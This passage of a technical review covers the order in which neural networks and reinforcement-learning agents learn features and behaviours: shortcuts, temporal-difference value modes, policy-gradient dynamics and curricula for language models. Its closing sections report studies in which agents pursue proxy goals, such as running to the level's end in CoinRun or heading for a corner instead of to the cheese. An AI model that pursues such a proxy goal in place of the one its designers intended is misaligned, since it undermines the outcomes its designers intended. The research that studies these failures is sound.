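They tested the prediction on coloured digits. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape. When colour was less reliable, the switch happened with less data. In another version, each image also carried a small watermark from a large set of patterns. The watermarks predicted the training labels better than shape did, but would be unreliable in a new environment. With more data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points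 had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

More data favours whichever feature best predicts the training labels. In Pezeshki and colleagues' digit test, colour predicted those labels more accurately than shape did, so a larger dataset of the same kind would probably not have led the network to rely on shape.

The compression account may also explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment kept using a feature that was right only 95% of the time. That feature was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so learning the bands as well would save only 0.1 bits per label, compared with 1 bit if there were no simple feature. The networks might therefore need about ten times as many examples to switch from the simple feature to the bands as to learn the bands on their own. This is a rough estimate, but it means the two results needn't conflict.

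The method is seriously limited as a forecasting tool because researchers must already know the competing features and be able to build datasets that isolate each one. Marty and colleagues also assume that the features are separate, whereas a real network may combine several partly reliable ones.

### Conditions for lock-in and for correction

If the training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, neither more examples nor more training steps will shift the network toward the intended feature. Switching the cleaning robot from squared loss to cross-entropy doesn't help either. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights would keep growing, and in the diagonal network the rug's share of the output would rise from 98% to above 99%.

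If the training data contain some counterexamples to the shortcut, the loss function and any penalty on the weights determine whether training can completely remove the model's reliance on it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression in which only the intended feature determines the labels, apart from random noise. With enough data and no penalty, the fully trained model's expected reliance on the shortcut is zero. A penalty on the squared weights brings some reliance back. They also prove that the penalty that minimizes error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance increases with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by ordinary test performance can therefore preserve some reliance on the shortcut.

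In the robot example, a small penalty is enough to keep the rug in control. When rug and dirt conflict at 1% of spots, unpenalized regression eventually gives the rug a weight of 0 and dirt a weight of 1. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights changes the final weights to about 0.29 for the rug and 0.39 for dirt. Dirt on a bare floor then gets an output of −0.2, so the robot drives past it no matter how long it trains.

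The total amount of data matters, as well as the share of counterexamples in it. If 1% of 1,000 examples are counterexamples, there are only ten, and a large network can memorize them. It then learns nothing more from them, which may be what happened in Shah and colleagues' networks. Training on fresh examples at every step prevents this, and both LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory and Qiu and colleagues' main experiments rely on it.

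Training length matters most when counterexamples are rare but not absent. In the idealized exclusive-or calculation, if training stopped at t = 50, the intended feature would be in control if 10% of examples were counterexamples, and the shortcut would be in control if 1% were, even though both networks would have learned the features in the same order.

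## In what order does temporal-difference learning acquire values?

The models discussed so far learn from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets only rewards, often long after the actions that led to them. Many agents therefore learn to predict future reward, and temporal-difference (TD) learning trains each prediction partly on other predictions. This changes which part of the solution the agent finishes learning first.

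### Values, and an update without a fixed loss

At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a flat. It picks an action using its policy (its rule for choosing actions), receives a reward and moves to another state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

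A state's value equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. TD learning uses this relationship as a training signal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V is the current estimate and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the TD error. The target contains V(s′), which is itself an estimate, and training on one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, waits to see how much reward actually arrives and uses that total as the target.

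*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) points out that TD updates don't follow the gradient of any fixed loss. Suppose state A leads to state B, but B never leads back to A. Raising V(B) then changes the update to V(A), while raising V(A) has no effect on the update to V(B). If both updates were gradients of one loss, these two effects would be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

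However, Ollivier (2018) proved in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that the average TD update is a gradient step if, in the long run, the agent makes every move as often as its reverse. The loss is then (1 − γ) times the mean squared error in the values, plus γ times half the mean squared change in that error from one state to the next. An error shared by all states appears only in the first term, which is small when γ is close to 1.

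### One rate per eigenvector

Suppose the agent stores a separate estimate for every state in a table, keeps its policy fixed and visits all states equally often. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and R the list of expected rewards. For small learning rates, the average update becomes

dV/dt = R + γPV − V

The right-hand side is zero at the true values V*. Subtracting the two equations gives an equation for the error e = V − V*:

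de/dt = −(I − γP)e

where I is the identity matrix. If P is symmetric, its eigenvectors are independent modes. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−(1 − γλ)t). Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this result and contrast it with Monte Carlo learning, where every mode has a rate of 1.

For example, suppose an agent moves around four rooms in a ring, going to either neighbouring room with equal probability, and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves one particular room. The transition matrix has eigenvalue 1 for the level common to all four rooms, 0 for differences between opposite rooms, and −1 for a pattern that alternates around the ring. With γ = 0.9, these parts of the values are learned at rates of 0.1, 1 and 1.9. The common level is therefore 90% learned at t = 23, the differences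 between opposite rooms at t = 2.3, and the alternating pattern at t = 1.2.

| Time t | Rewarded room | Each neighbour | Opposite room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| 30 | 3.01 | 2.24 | 2.01 |
| True value | 3.13 | 2.37 | 2.13 |

By t = 3, the gap in value between the rewarded room and the opposite room is 0.95, close to its final size of 1, but the average value is only 26% of what it should be.

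The common level doesn't start late, but it finishes last because it has the furthest to go. At t = 1 it has reached 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the alternating part. This order assumes small steps. If each update completely replaced the old estimate with its target, the alternating error would flip sign and shrink by only 10% each time, as slowly as the error in the common level.

Learning the common level late may do little harm. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, note that adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect policy improvement, the step in which an agent uses its values to choose better actions. They also propose estimating the average value separately, from the average reward. But other slow modes do affect choices. In a ring of 40 rooms, the mode that distinguishes one half of the ring from the other has a rate of 0.11,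 hardly faster than the common level. An agent far from the reward needs that mode to choose the right direction.

The TD error understates the remaining error in these slow modes. If every estimate is 10 too low and γ = 0.9, the average TD error is only 1.

### Value spreads backwards from reward

Many tasks run in one direction, and the eigenvalues can then be misleading. Consider a corridor in which the agent always walks forward and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last state. Every eigenvalue of P is zero, so the formula for symmetric matrices would suggest that all states learn at the same rate. But a state can't gain value until the state after it has some. Solving the equations one state at a time gives

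V(t) = γᵏ × [1 − exp(−t)(1 + t + t²/2! + … + tᵏ/k!)]

for a state k steps before the last one. The last state is half learned at t = 0.7, the state five steps earlier at t = 5.7, and the state ten steps earlier at t = 10.7. Under Monte Carlo learning, all of them would be half learned at t = 0.7.

*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same backward spread in networks that learn features. It studies a task with H stages, a reward that depends on the agent's action only at the last stage, and a separate two-layer ReLU network for each stage. Stage h can receive its first informative update only at update H − h + 1, so with ten stages the first stage can't receive one until the tenth update. Later stages don't need to be accurate by then, because a stage can learn from even a rough estimate at the next stage.

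Because the agent explores at random in this task, both actions are equally valuable at every stage but the last. A useful signal travels back only because each target uses the value of the better action at the next stage. The signal also weakens quickly. In the smallest version of the task that the theorem covers, the difference in value between the two actions is at least 96 times smaller at each earlier stage. This result is specific to the constructed task, but it shows that the agent can receive a signal at early stages long before it can use that signal to choose well there.

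### Adding the network's own bias

In a lazy network, the error equation becomes de/dt = −K(I − γP)e, where K is the neural tangent kernel. This kernel usually favours learning smooth patterns first, which counteracts the order in the table of rooms.

If K and P have the same eigenvectors, their effects multiply. Suppose that in the four-room ring, an update to one room changes each neighbour by half as much and the opposite room by a fifth as much. The rates are then:

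| Part of the value function | Supervised regression with this kernel | TD with a table | TD with this kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common level | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Difference between opposite rooms | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating pattern | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

The combined order differs from both of the others. At γ = 0.9, the common level finishes before the alternating pattern only if its kernel eigenvalue is more than 19 times as large. In general, K and P don't share eigenvectors. Lyle and colleagues note that when they don't, there is usually no simple formula for the rates, and training can diverge.

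"Smooth" also means different things for K and P. For P, a smooth function changes little between one state and the next one the agent visits, while for K it usually changes little between states that look alike. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, built tasks in which a state is a number between 0 and 1 and each of two actions moves it according to a jagged rule. The further ahead the agent had to look, the more high-frequency detail the value function contained. In such tasks, bootstrapping and the network's bias may both delay learning of the long-range part of the value function.

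A four-layer network fitted these values poorly after 400 passes through the data. It did no better when trained directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping was not the main cause. Training for 2,000 passes improved the fit, but tripling the depth didn't. Adding an input layer of sine waves gave a good fit within 400 passes.

Yang and colleagues found that this improved network was still off by a large constant when its targets came from a target network, an older copy of the network used to keep the targets stable. The constant error disappeared when they removed the copy. This is consistent with the network learning the common level last and the copy slowing that learning further, but they did not test that explanation.

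Frozen targets also simplify the mathematics. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) gives a closed-form solution for infinitely wide networks with frozen targets and changing batches of data. Between target updates, training is ordinary kernel regression, so the kernel determines the order in which the network learns. Each update then lets reward information travel one step further back.

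Without bootstrapping, value learning follows the same order as regression. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a model in which each episode has a single state and the agent commits to all its movements at the start. The agent learns each linear part of the value function at a rate proportional to the variance of the corresponding state feature.

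### Plateaus caused by sampling noise

The equations above average over all possible transitions, but a real agent sees only a sample. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) calculate how this sampling affects learning when the value estimate is a weighted sum of many fixed features and the policy doesn't change.

They assume, without proof, that learning depends only on the features' means and on their correlations within and between time steps, so that normally distributed features with the same statistics would give the same learning curve. The assumption held up well in simulations of an agent wandering around a two-dimensional grid, even for single training runs, but it can fail when there are few features.

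The modes in this model are eigenvectors of the matrix

A = Σ − γΣ₊

where Σ records how the features correlate at the same time step and Σ₊ how they correlate with the features one step later. For a table of equally visited states, A is proportional to I − γP, so the earlier rates are a special case. Bordelon and colleagues used the modes to explain why the agent learned values faster for a reward spread over the grid than for a sparse one. More of the first value function lay in fast modes.

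With a constant learning rate η and batches of B episodes, the error stops falling at a level proportional to ηγ²/B. In the four-room example, even when all the values are correct, a move from a neighbouring room to the rewarded one produces a TD error of +0.45, and a move to the opposite room produces −0.45. These errors average to zero, but each one still disturbs the estimates, which keeps the error from falling further. In the equivalent supervised problem, the noise vanishes once the network fits the labels.

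This plateau won't end with more training at the same settings, unlike a plateau near a saddle. Bordelon and colleagues saw similar plateaus when they evaluated a fixed policy on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

Lowering the learning rate over time removes the plateau. If the rate falls as n^(−0.2) after n updates, the error eventually falls at the same pace, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as many updates. If the rate falls much faster, training stops before the slow modes are complete. The best schedule lowers the rate at a pace between these two.

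Reward shaping can also speed up learning. The designer adds a bonus to each reward so that each state's value shifts by a known amount. This doesn't change how fast each mode is learned, but it changes how much there is to learn in each. In the four-room ring, subtracting the average reward of 0.25 from every reward lowers all the values by 2.5, which removes the slow common level. Shaping can instead slow learning if it moves more of the value function into slow modes.

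### What early targets do to a network

When values are stored in a table, the order in which they were learned has no further effect once they are correct. Lyle and colleagues argue that the order can have a lasting effect on a network. Early TD targets vary sharply between states, and fitting them may teach the network to treat each state separately.

To measure this, they recorded how an update on one state changed the predictions for others. Agents trained with TD learning on Atari games with frequent rewards became more like lookup tables during training, but agents trained without rewards did not. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, networks that learned only values also generalized less between states than networks that learned a policy, at least early in training.

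They then trained fresh networks to copy the final policies of ProcGen agents. The copies did clearly better than the originals on new levels in five games. This is consistent with lasting damage from early TD targets, but the copies also had the advantage of fixed targets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Near-term signals as possible proxies

Suppose the cleaning robot picks up dirt, carries it for ten steps and gets a reward when it empties the load into a bin. By t = 3 in the corridor model, the value of standing at the bin with a load is 95% learned, while the value of picking up dirt is 0.03% learned. A network might generalize the value of being at the bin with a load to being there without one, and the robot could then start visiting bins when it has nothing to drop.

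That is an inference from the equations, because none of these studies tests whether agents take up proxy goals. A proxy doesn't always gain value first. If the agent were rewarded at the moment it picked up dirt, the dirt under its brush would gain value before the sight of a distant rug.

Discounting could produce a similar preference regardless of learning order. At γ = 0.9, picking up dirt ten steps before the reward is worth only 35% as much as standing at the bin with a load, even after training. An experiment would have to separate the two effects, for instance by comparing TD with Monte Carlo learning at the same discount factor.

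The early preference should also fade if the robot keeps visiting bins empty-handed and receiving no reward. It might last longer if the robot's behaviour meant it rarely visited the states that would correct its estimates. Most of the solvable models here can't represent this feedback, because they hold the policy fixed while the values are learned.

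## In what order does policy-gradient training acquire behaviours?

Policy-gradient training can only strengthen behaviours that the agent tries. A classifier is trained on every example however badly it performs, but a policy-gradient agent generates its own training data, which change as it learns. The order in which it acquires behaviours therefore depends on both the reward and what it already tends to do.

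### One behaviour and one alternative

Suppose an agent chooses between a behaviour and an alternative. It picks the behaviour with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is a trainable number called a logit. Let A be the reward advantage, meaning the reward for the behaviour minus the reward for the alternative. The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is A p(1 − p), so following the gradient uphill gives dθ/dt = A p(1 − p). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

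dp/dt = A p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p comes from sampling, because an agent that rarely tries the behaviour rarely receives the reward for it. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ray Interference* that this factor disappears if the agent learns from correct answers, which gives dθ/dt = 1 − p. One factor of 1 − p arises because an action's logit moves less when the agent was already likely to choose it, as *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains.

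If the behaviour starts at probability p₀, it reaches one half at time

t = (1/A) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For a rare behaviour the first term dominates, so the time is roughly 1/(A p₀). For example, an agent might initially show the useful behaviour 10% of the time in one task, with an advantage of 0.2, and 1% of the time in a separate task, with an advantage of 1.

| Time to reach one half | Starts at 10%, advantage 0.2 | Starts at 1%, advantage 1 |
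|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 66 | 108 |
| Natural policy gradient | 11 | 4.6 |
| Supervised learning from correct answers | 3.1 | 5.6 |

The agent acquires the common behaviour first, although the rare one has five times the advantage. The rare one would need about eight times the common one's advantage for the agent to acquire both at the same time. But if the rare one started at a probability of 2% instead of 1%, it would reach one half at t = 57 and be acquired first. A few demonstrations before reinforcement learning could therefore reverse the order without changing the reward.

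The update rule can also reverse the order. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) explains that natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, adds rewards directly to the logits. The equation becomes dp/dt = A p(1 − p), so the time taken to learn a behaviour depends on its starting probability only logarithmically.

### Behaviours that compete

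If both behaviours are options in the same choice, the one learned first can later be replaced by the other. Suppose a common behaviour starts at 10% probability and earns a reward of 0.2, a rare one starts at 1% and earns 1, and a default action takes up the other 89% and earns nothing. In a numerical solution with one logit per action, the common behaviour passes 50% at about t = 31 and peaks at about 69%. The rare one then overtakes it, passing 50% at about t = 59. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the same two stages for language models, where training first raises the probability of rewarded tokens that were already likely, and only later that of unlikely tokens with higher reward.

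*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a theorem that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy if the learning rate is small enough and the agent has a separate logit for every action in every state. This guarantee is of little practical use if the rare behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million, because learning it then takes about a million units of time.

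When two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a model that mixes several fixed policies and trains only their weights. Suppose the cleaning robot starts out heading for rugs in 10% of episodes, looking for dirt in 5%, and doing nothing useful in the rest. In training, the first two policies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, the robot heads for rugs in about 95% of episodes and looks for dirt in about 4%. The ratio between them is then more than 20 to 1, whereas natural policy gradient would have kept it at 2 to 1.

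Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to answer half the time as "Alice", who solves questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. This confirms that training selects the better-rewarded policy, but it doesn't test the result about equal rewards. The theory assumes fixed policies, whereas real training can change them. It also describes behaviour without distinguishing motives such as reward-seeking.

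Behaviours can also compete across tasks if they share weights. Schaul and colleagues analyze an agent that faces two situations, each with a different correct action, and has one weight that favours the same action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation, then

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the matching equation. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, J₁ is falling while J₂ rises. The agent learns the second task at the expense of the first, and is then left near a saddle where it almost never earns reward on the first. In simulations with eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when the agent learned from correct answers or from randomly chosen actions. Learning from data that the current policy did not generate can also speed up convergence under certain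 conditions, according to *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026).

### Reward after a series of correct decisions

Agents often have to make many decisions before they receive any reward. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* as *RL Perceptron*, 2025) solves a model of this situation. In each episode the agent makes T yes-or-no decisions. For each, it receives a list of random numbers and answers with the sign of their weighted sum. A "teacher" with fixed weights defines the right answers, which the agent never sees. The agent finds out only at the end of the episode whether it has earned the reward, and then adjusts its weights to favour the decisions it made, in proportion to that reward. This is a simplified form of REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method.

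When the number of inputs is large, two quantities describe the whole course of learning. R is the overlap between the agent's weights and the teacher's, and Q is the squared size of the agent's weights. If the agent earns a reward only when all T decisions are right, then

dR/dt = (η/√(2π)) × (1 + R/√Q) × P^(T−1)

where η is the learning rate multiplied by the reward, and P is the probability that a single decision is right. A similar equation governs Q. The last factor is the probability that the other T − 1 decisions are all right. For T = 12 it is 1/2,048 at the start, when every decision is a coin flip. It rises to 4% once the agent gets 75% of decisions right and to 57% at 95%. Learning therefore begins with a plateau that grows longer with T and ends in a rapid jump. The same network has no plateau when it learns from correct answers. Simulations with 900 inputs closely matched the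 equations.

Shortening the plateau can reduce final accuracy. A penalty for failed episodes gives the agent a signal from the beginning, but a large penalty can create a second stable solution with poor accuracy, and an agent that starts from random weights will very probably end up there. When Patel and colleagues rewarded any episode with at least n of 13 decisions right, a lower n sped up early learning but reduced final accuracy, because the reward also reinforced the agent's mistakes.

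They looked for this trade-off between speed and accuracy in two video games. In a modified version of Bossfight, an agent with a single-layer network had to dodge projectiles for 100 time steps. Agents trained with four lives improved faster at first, but those trained with one life eventually did better when both were tested with one life. The evidence from Pong is less complete. There, a deep network had to keep the ball in play for 30 to 90 steps to earn a reward, and longer requirements slowed learning as predicted. Agents with a 70-step requirement later started improving faster than those with shorter ones. But the experiment ended before agents with a 90-step requirement had caught up, and before any of the agents had reached their final accuracy.

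The agent's decisions in this model don't affect what it observes next, and it has only one skill to learn. The equations therefore predict when it will learn that skill rather than which of several behaviours it will learn first. They suggest that an agent trained separately on tasks with 4 and 12 decisions would start learning the shorter task about 256 times as fast.

### Easy problems that make hard ones learnable

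Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models on mathematics and programming. An automatic checker scores the final answer, so long problems are difficult in the same way as long episodes in the RL perceptron. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training on a mix of short and long problems.

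Each problem in their model is a chain of L operations. A small transformer can already perform any single operation but has to learn which one to apply at each step. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next step minus that of an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves the whole problem with probability of about Δ^L, and the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

This gives the following values for problems of three lengths:

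| Δ | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

At first, only the short problems provide a usable gradient. Training on them makes each step more reliable, which eventually makes the longer problems learnable. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the model progresses from easy to hard problems even though the training set mixes all lengths. The table understates the advantage of short problems, because a given set of weights produces a smaller Δ on a longer problem.

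Training progresses more smoothly when the gaps between problem lengths are small. If each length is a small multiple of the one before, the longer problems become learnable while the shorter ones are still improving the model. If the gap is large, the model solves the shorter problems almost perfectly before the longer ones become learnable, so 1 − Δ is tiny and progress nearly stops. Huang and colleagues prove that large gaps produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps, and that smaller gaps shorten the plateaus by a factor that is a power of the number of possible states.

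In a small-scale test, a transformer made steady progress when trained on a mixture of problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps. On a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, it stayed near zero on the longer problems, although 35 steps should be easier than 45. The researchers then trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, to multiply numbers. The smaller one quickly learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers but made no progress in 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers alone. When its training set covered every length from three to nine digits, it learned them in order of length. With only three, six and nine digits, it stalled, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. These runs support the predicted plateaus, but when a model is still at zero at the end of training, we can't tell whether the predicted jump would follow.

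In this theory, problems differ in difficulty only by the number of steps they require. Huang and colleagues note that hard problems in practice may also need rarer skills or involve unfamiliar subjects, which would make it harder to predict the order in which a model learns them.

### Reaching the target before saving effort

The initial probability of a behaviour matters much less when the reward gives useful feedback everywhere. Vastola and Rajan also derived how an agent learns its policy in the pursuit model that gave the value-learning rates mentioned earlier. The agent plans a series of movements to intercept a moving target. Its reward falls with the effort of moving and with its squared final distance from the target.

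In the simplest version, the errors in the planned movements decay exponentially. With a learning rate of 1, the error in the final position shrinks at rate c + g, where c is the penalty on effort and g is the weight on reaching the target. Every other error shrinks at rate c. With c = 0.1 and g = 1, the agent removes 90% of the error in its final position by t = 2.1 but takes until t = 23 to do the same for the other errors. It therefore learns to reach the target long before it stops wasting effort on the way. The weights in the reward function set this order, so a designer could calculate it without sampling the agent's behaviour.

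This changes when rewards are sparse. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that picks a single number and earns a reward only near a target value. Let D be the agent's initial distance from the target, measured in units that combine the width of the rewarded region with the spread of the agent's exploration. When D is large and there is no penalty for effort, learning time grows roughly as exp(D²/2)/D². Doubling D from 3 to 6 makes learning take about 100,000 times as long. If the agent got feedback everywhere, doubling the distance would add only a small constant to the learning time.

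A penalty on effort can prevent learning. It creates a second optimum near zero action, where the agent saves effort but misses the target. For a target value of 1, the two optima can coexist only if the combined width is below about 0.38. When they do, an agent that starts near zero stays there, even if it would earn far more reward by reaching the target. In simulations, the useful training schedules began with exploration wide enough to leave only one optimum, and narrowed it once the agent was on the target's side. Narrowing too early left the agent stuck. The schedule can therefore determine whether an agent acquires a behaviour, even when the final task and reward are the same.

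Both models leave out much of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can't react to new observations during an episode, and its policy is linear, so it doesn't learn new internal features.

### Extrapolating a run that has already started

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a regularity in the weights of large language models that none of these theories predicts. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, they subtracted each model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterwards, kept only the strongest singular direction of each resulting matrix, rescaled it to the size of the full change, and added it back to the original model. These rank-one changes recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not show the same pattern.

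The rank-one direction also changed almost linearly with the model's accuracy, so Cai and colleagues extrapolated the final weights from early checkpoints. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | Extrapolated from that point | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
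| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Extrapolation closed nearly all of the remaining gap for DAPO, about two-thirds of it for GRPO and about half for RLOO. The method measures accuracy relative to the fully trained model, so these tests seem to have used one piece of information from the finished run, its accuracy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theoretical explanation for their findings.

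This kind of forecast needs a training run that is already under way, and it extends the direction the weights have taken without explaining why they took it. It gives a set of weights, which researchers would still have to test to find out what the model does. A prediction based instead on data, rewards and starting probabilities would be available before training, when designers could still change all three.

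Extrapolation could also miss a behaviour that is still on a plateau. In the two-action example, the behaviour that starts at 1% reaches only 1.6% by t = 40. Extending its logit in a straight line from there gives about 4% at t = 120, but the exact equation gives 89%. Extrapolation may have worked in these language models because the runs mostly strengthened behaviours that were already growing by the early checkpoints.

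## Do trained agents and language models take up proxy goals in a predictable order?

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents that were rewarded for touching a coin, which always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

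The researchers tested these agents only after training, so the results show which proxy the agents ended up with but not when they acquired it. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward couldn't show which one an agent was pursuing. To measure the order, researchers would have to save many checkpoints during training, test each one in levels where the coin has been moved, and record what the agent did.

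### A mouse that runs to the corner

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through training in this way. The agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. An episode ends when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, and the reward is larger the sooner it gets there. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the obvious proxy goal is to reach the corner.

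The agent went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed reliably for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if possible.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

So the agent took up the proxy first and dropped it later. Counterexamples to the proxy were common in its training data. A mouse that moves only up and left can reach a randomly placed cheese about 30% of the time, so it would find the cheese in only about half of all training episodes.

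A policy's regret is the gap between its average reward and the best possible average. At each phase change, the agent's regret fell sharply while a measure of its complexity rose sharply. Elliott and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases".

Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to work. Suppose a model has two weights and its regret is w₁². The second weight doesn't matter, so the weights with regret below some small ε form a strip. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip 10 times narrower. If the regret is w₁² + w₂² instead, these weights form a disc, and the same change in ε makes its area 100 times smaller. The area scales as ε^(1/2) for the strip and as ε for the disc, and the exponents, 1/2 and 1, are the local learning coefficients. A more complex policy has a higher coefficient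 because fewer nearby settings of the weights work equally well.

In a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights around the trained ones and measuring how much the regret rises on average.

### Why simple policies should come first

Elliott and colleagues predicted the staircases from an idealized learner that keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights instead of using gradient descent. After n recorded episodes, each probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(−n × estimated regret). If the episodes come from earlier versions of the agent, the regret estimate reweights them by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions.

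They proved that this learner concentrates on the solutions with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ ln n

where λ is the local learning coefficient and smaller terms are left out. With few episodes, the second term can outweigh differences in regret, so the learner prefers simple policies. The first term grows faster, so with enough data a policy with lower regret wins even if it is complex.

For example, suppose three policies roughly like the mouse's have the following made-up values:

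| Policy | Regret | λ | Total at n = 100 | Total at n = 1,000 | Total at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift up and left | 0.5 | 10 | **96** | 569 | 5,092 |
| Head for the corner | 0.2 | 50 | 250 | **545** | 2,461 |
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 150 | 691 | 1,036 | **1,382** |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. The learner switches to the second policy at about 910 episodes and to the third at about 4,170.

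The second switch depends on how often the cheese lies away from the corner. If such episodes were ten times rarer, heading for the corner would have a regret of 0.02, and the switch would come at about 54,500 episodes, or 13 times later. If the cheese were always in the corner, heading there would have no regret and the learner would never stop doing it. This matches the pattern for shortcuts in classifiers, where the correction comes later if counterexamples are rare and never comes if there are none.

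The theorem covers only the idealized learner. The gridworld experiment supports the hypothesis that gradient descent behaves similarly, but only in one small environment. Also, the n in the formula is the amount of data, not the number of training steps.

The theory's forecast is qualitative. It predicted that regret would fall as complexity rose, but estimating a policy's complexity requires weights that already implement the policy. A designer who hadn't thought of the corner as a possible goal therefore couldn't have found it by comparing the complexity of policies.

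### Changes inside the mouse

A second study of the same gridworld, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), examines which situations shape the network in each phase. A susceptibility measures how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese became slightly more common in training. A large value suggests that the part matters for handling that arrangement.

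During the first two phases, the arrangements with the cheese above or to the left of the mouse had by far the largest susceptibilities. The others began to matter only around the change to the third phase. Elliott and colleagues altered the training distribution and showed that the arrangements that stood out in the first phase help cause the change from the second phase to the third. The proxy phase may therefore help produce the intended behaviour as well as delay it, much as an easy term in a staircase target helps a network find the harder ones.

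Late in the third phase, the agent's policy was almost fixed, but several measures of the network's complexity kept falling together. A record of the agent's behaviour would not show this reorganization. The susceptibilities at the end of training also held traces of when earlier phase changes had happened.

The researchers then trained agents with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. Although nothing in the data favoured any direction, altering the network's internal activity was still, on average, less effective at steering the agent away from some directions than others. Changing the training distribution made certain directions more likely to become hard to steer away from. So in a balanced environment, even perfect knowledge of the data might not be enough to forecast which direction an agent will favour.

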